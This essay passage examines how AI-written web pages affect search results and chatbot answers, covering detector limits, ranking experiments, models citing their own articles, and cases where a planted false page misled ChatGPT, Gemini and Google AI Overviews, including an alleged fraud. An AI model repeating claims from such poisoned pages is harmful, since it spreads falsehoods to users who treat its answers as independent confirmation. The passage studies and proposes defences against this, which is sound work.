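All of these estimates rely on software that looks for patterns typical of AI writing, and its accuracy depends on which model wrote the text. Graphite tested its three detectors on articles by GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and each detector missed fewer than 2% on average. But it didn't test AI-written articles that a person had edited afterwards.

Cheaper detectors can completely miss text from newer models. In September 2026, the DeGenTWeb team generated 67 websites with the latest version of Wix, a commercial website builder. Their method, which relied on a free detector, identified none of them. It also missed every test site they made with GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3. With Pangram, a commercial detector, the method caught all 67 Wix sites, but checking 100,000 sites with Pangram would cost more than $100,000, compared with about $300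 with the free detector. The researchers therefore treat their figures as minimums.

Even Pangram may miss many AI-written pages. Allaham and Diakopoulos tested it on 105 articles from sites that journalists had reported as AI-written, and it classed 31% as human. Some of those may have been written by people, since nobody confirmed how each article was written. Detectors also mistake human writing for AI writing. The DeGenTWeb method flagged a site that hosts the Bible, probably because language models can predict that text so well.

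Even a perfect detector of AI writing couldn't show whether a page's information came from a chatbot. A local reporter who attends a council meeting and asks Claude to tidy up the article has still produced new evidence, although the prose is AI-written. If a blogger gets a fact from ChatGPT and writes it up by hand, a detector would classify the page as human-written even though it adds no new evidence. The AI-written share of search results is therefore only a rough guide to how often those results would repeat a chatbot's mistake.

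### Filling the top ten with AI pages

Yu and colleagues tested what happens to search results as AI-written pages accumulate. They used Google to find ten web pages for each of 1,000 questions from MS MARCO, a public collection of search queries with reference answers. They then had GPT-5-nano, a small and cheap model, write 20 more pages per question, each combining a random selection of the original ten. They told the model to write like a search-marketing specialist and include distinctive keywords from those pages.

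They added the new pages one at a time, raising the AI share of the pool from zero to two-thirds. At each step, a ranker picked the ten best pages and GPT-5-nano used them to answer the question. The ranker was either BM25, a standard formula that scores pages by how well their words match the query, or GPT-5-nano itself.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with deliberately misleading pages. A model wrote an engaging article without seeing the originals, then replaced facts in it with plausible wrong ones. The table shows the share of AI pages in the top ten results for each version of the experiment.

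| AI share of all pages | Rewritten pages, keyword ranker | Rewritten pages, model ranker | Misleading pages, keyword ranker | Misleading pages, model ranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 43% | 45% | 14% | Under 0.1% |
| 50% | 68% | 76% | 24% | Under 0.1% |
| 67% | 81% | 80% | 19% | Under 0.1% |

At the last step, a ranker that chose at random would have filled 67% of the top ten with AI pages. With the rewritten pages, both rankers' shares were well above that, which isn't surprising, because the model had written those pages to rank highly.

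The answers hardly changed. With only the original pages, about 68% were right. When rewritten pages made up two-thirds of the pool, 68% were right with the keyword ranker and 70% with the model ranker. The rewritten pages were correct on the question more often than the original pages from Google (67% compared with 52%). Combining several pages seems to have filled gaps in individual ones.

The misleading pages reduced accuracy slightly more. With the keyword ranker, it fell only from 68% to 66%, although about two of the top ten results were misleading. The model that wrote the answers almost never cited those pages. A person who opens links from the same list doesn't have the model to filter them out and may pick a misleading one.

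The result for misleading pages is probably too optimistic. Their author had not seen the original pages or received a list of keywords, so the keyword ranker may have ranked them low because they matched poorly rather than because they were false. Someone trying to deceive people could easily add the keywords. "Misleading" is also a loose description, since 38% of these pages still gave the right answer.

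### What stable accuracy leaves out

This experiment is somewhat reassuring for people who only want an answer, because a results page full of competent AI summaries was about as useful as the pages they summarised.

AI-written pages are especially a problem for someone who wants to confirm an answer, because several of them can repeat a mistake from the same original page. Yu and colleagues measured how often the final answer was right, but not how often the top ten pages gave the same wrong answer.

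Testing accuracy can't replace that measurement, because a search engine could do as well as before on every accuracy test and still be much less useful as a second opinion. In the earlier calculation with a chatbot and a search engine, copying made their agreement much weaker evidence without changing the accuracy of either.

The experiment also covers only one generation of copying. Every rewritten page drew directly on the ten pages from Google, which stayed in the pool throughout. On the real web, AI pages can draw on earlier AI pages, and the originals may disappear or fall in the rankings.

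### When models retrieve their own answers

Druck and Smith simulated many rounds of copying. They collected the pages that ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews had cited for 1,019 questions, gave the pages to a model and had it answer each question ten times. Then they had the model expand one of its answers into an online article, put the article among the sources, and asked again. They ran versions of this experiment 1,528 times with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

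In 79.6% of the runs, the ten replies ended up nearly the same. For questions that compare things, this meant all ten named exactly the same items. For other questions, it meant the two replies in every pair the researchers sampled were paraphrases of each other. The replies didn't converge when the researchers added no self-written articles.

One question asked for the best current streamers on Twitch, a live video site. At first, Kai Cenat appeared in all ten replies, xQc in five and Squeezie in two. After five rounds, every streamer appeared in either all of the replies or none. xQc was in all ten, while Ninja, whom the model had often named at first, appeared in none. When the researchers repeated the simulation nine times, different streamers remained each time. The final consensus depended partly on which replies happened to become articles, but a user who asked the model several times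 would have seen only that its answers agreed.

One article was often enough to start this. On comparison questions in one version of the simulation, replacing a single source with the model's own article raised the share with identical lists from 3% to 23%. The model cited its own articles 39% of the time, other AI-written pages 9% and human-written pages 7%. Its own articles were better organised and answered the question more directly, but even among pages that scored full marks for these qualities, it cited its own nearly three times as often. So it seems to have favoured its own answers rather than AI writing in general.

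These results don't show that the same thing is happening on the web. The simulations added no new human pages, which would compete with the AI ones, and commercial chatbots may already filter out near-duplicates. Druck and Smith work for Graphite, which advises companies on how to appear in search results and AI answers, so they have a business interest in what influences chatbot answers. They have published their raw data.

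They also left out questions with one correct answer, because identical replies to those are desirable. That excludes the facts that are easiest to check, such as a thesis title. Replies about such facts could converge on a wrong answer, and the simulations don't measure how often that would happen.

Asking another company's model may not restore the variety of sources. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic random sets of 30 real research papers and let them cite at most ten from each set. The researchers hid who had really written the papers, their dates and their citation counts. The models favoured much the same papers, and models from different companies agreed almost as closely as models from the same company. Eight human experts showed no comparable shared preference, although one expert did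 most of the work and all the papers were on a single topic. Two chatbots could therefore rely on the same page even when many others were available.

### One false page, several AI products

In February 2026, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain misled two chatbots with an article on his own website, which gets little traffic. The article, "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs", described competitive eating as popular among technology journalists and cited a contest in South Dakota, he recalled in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini both repeated the story of his talent, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*.

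Anyone who checked ChatGPT's answer with Gemini would have found that the two companies' models agreed because both relied on the same page. Gizmodo notes that almost nobody searches for this topic, so Germain's article had little competition. But small companies and ordinary people can be just as obscure.

*How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral* (Elliott, 2026) describes a more serious case. Elliott was investigating a Texas businessman who seemed to be struggling to fund a single oil refinery. Shortly before publication, Elliott and his colleagues found the website of another of the man's companies, Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals. According to the site, the company had more than 850 employees and oil storage at six hubs around the world. Google's AI Overview appeared to confirm this, and another overview listed the company among the winners of an industry award.

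The company is legally registered, but the rest of what its website says appears to be fictional. ProPublica's reporters searched for the company's executives and found no trace of them. The site's Texas phone numbers were also listed online for a baklava caterer, a taxi service and a doctor's office. The site's code contained a leftover message inviting its owner to request a feature "in your next prompt", and the website's registration led to a firm that sells an AI website builder for $2.99 a month. A search for the company's name led back to its website, but ordinary searches were still useful because the reporters looked for things that a real company would have left elsewhere.

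Criminals may already be exploiting AI overviews in search results. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Dupré, 2026) reports an FBI allegation that an Oregon man used manipulated overviews to pass as a professional American football player. He and a partner allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of women. A victim who looked him up, as people are advised to do, could have been misled by the search results.

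Publishing a correction doesn't always stop chatbots from giving misinformation. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked AI models about fake images and false claims that were circulating online. Several gave misinformation both before and after the charity published articles about them.

### Automated fact-checkers

Some developers have automated fact-checking with search engines. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind introduced SAFE, an early example that used a language model to split a long answer into individual facts, search Google for each one, and judge whether the results supported it. Gemini's former double-check button did something similar for ordinary users. People now use any chatbot with search in the same way when they ask it whether a claim is true.

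An automated checker can test far more claims than a person would, but it takes its evidence from the same pages. If a chatbot repeats a false claim from a page and the checker finds that page, the checker will approve the answer. Elliott's team could telephone the company, but a checker that only reads search results would have had only the company's website and possibly other pages based on it.

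A false page misleads more people when a checker accepts it than when a single user believes it, because the checker will approve the same error for everyone who asks. Search results that repeat more of a chatbot's answers will also agree with it more often. A company that used this agreement to measure its chatbot's accuracy could therefore see an improvement while the chatbot made as many mistakes as before.

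Visokay and colleagues point out that the public web is a main source of training text for new language models. False claims on AI-written pages could therefore be learned by later models. Such a model could repeat a false claim without searching, and a later search would then seem to confirm it from a separate source.

### Ranking pages by where their claims come from

Yu and colleagues propose that search engines rank pages by where their information comes from, as well as by relevance and accuracy. They also suggest screening pages before adding them to the index. They did not test any of these defences in their experiments.

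One proposed way to screen for AI-written pages is a "perplexity filter", which would flag text that is unusually predictable to a language model. The free detector that failed on the new Wix sites relies on much the same signal. It scored text on the older Wix sites as noticeably machine-like, but the typical page on the new ones scored like human writing. A perplexity filter would catch text from cheap, older models but miss text from the best current ones.

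Druck and Smith consider removing AI-written pages from a chatbot's search results. But in their simulations, one article written by the chatbot itself could be enough to make its replies less varied, so a filter that missed a few might not help much. They also suggest removing near-duplicates to make the sources more varied, but this could backfire when pages agree because the answer is well established. For example, ten correct pages about the boiling point of water should look alike, and favoring variety might promote a wrong one.

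A "provenance graph", which would record which pages draw on which others, would come closer to what a checker needs. A search engine could use it to recognise ten articles based on one press release as a single source, and to flag well-written pages that give little indication of where their facts came from. It would work on copied claims whether a person or a model wrote the page, and it wouldn't penalise a local reporter who used Claude to tidy up original work.

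The DeGenTWeb study found 18 mostly AI-written sites, on subjects such as recipes and home life, that collected advertising money through the same Google account. Together they held more than 290,000 posts, and each site credited all its articles to one invented author. Another 32 sites looked identical and shared the same code. A search engine could use these connections to avoid presenting one owner's pages as several independent sources.

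Tracing individual claims is much harder, because many pages don't name their sources. The blogger who got Kalai's title from ChatGPT probably wouldn't say so. A provenance graph could mark the title as unsourced, but it would also have to mark a correct title as unsourced if a blogger had copied it from the thesis without adding a link.
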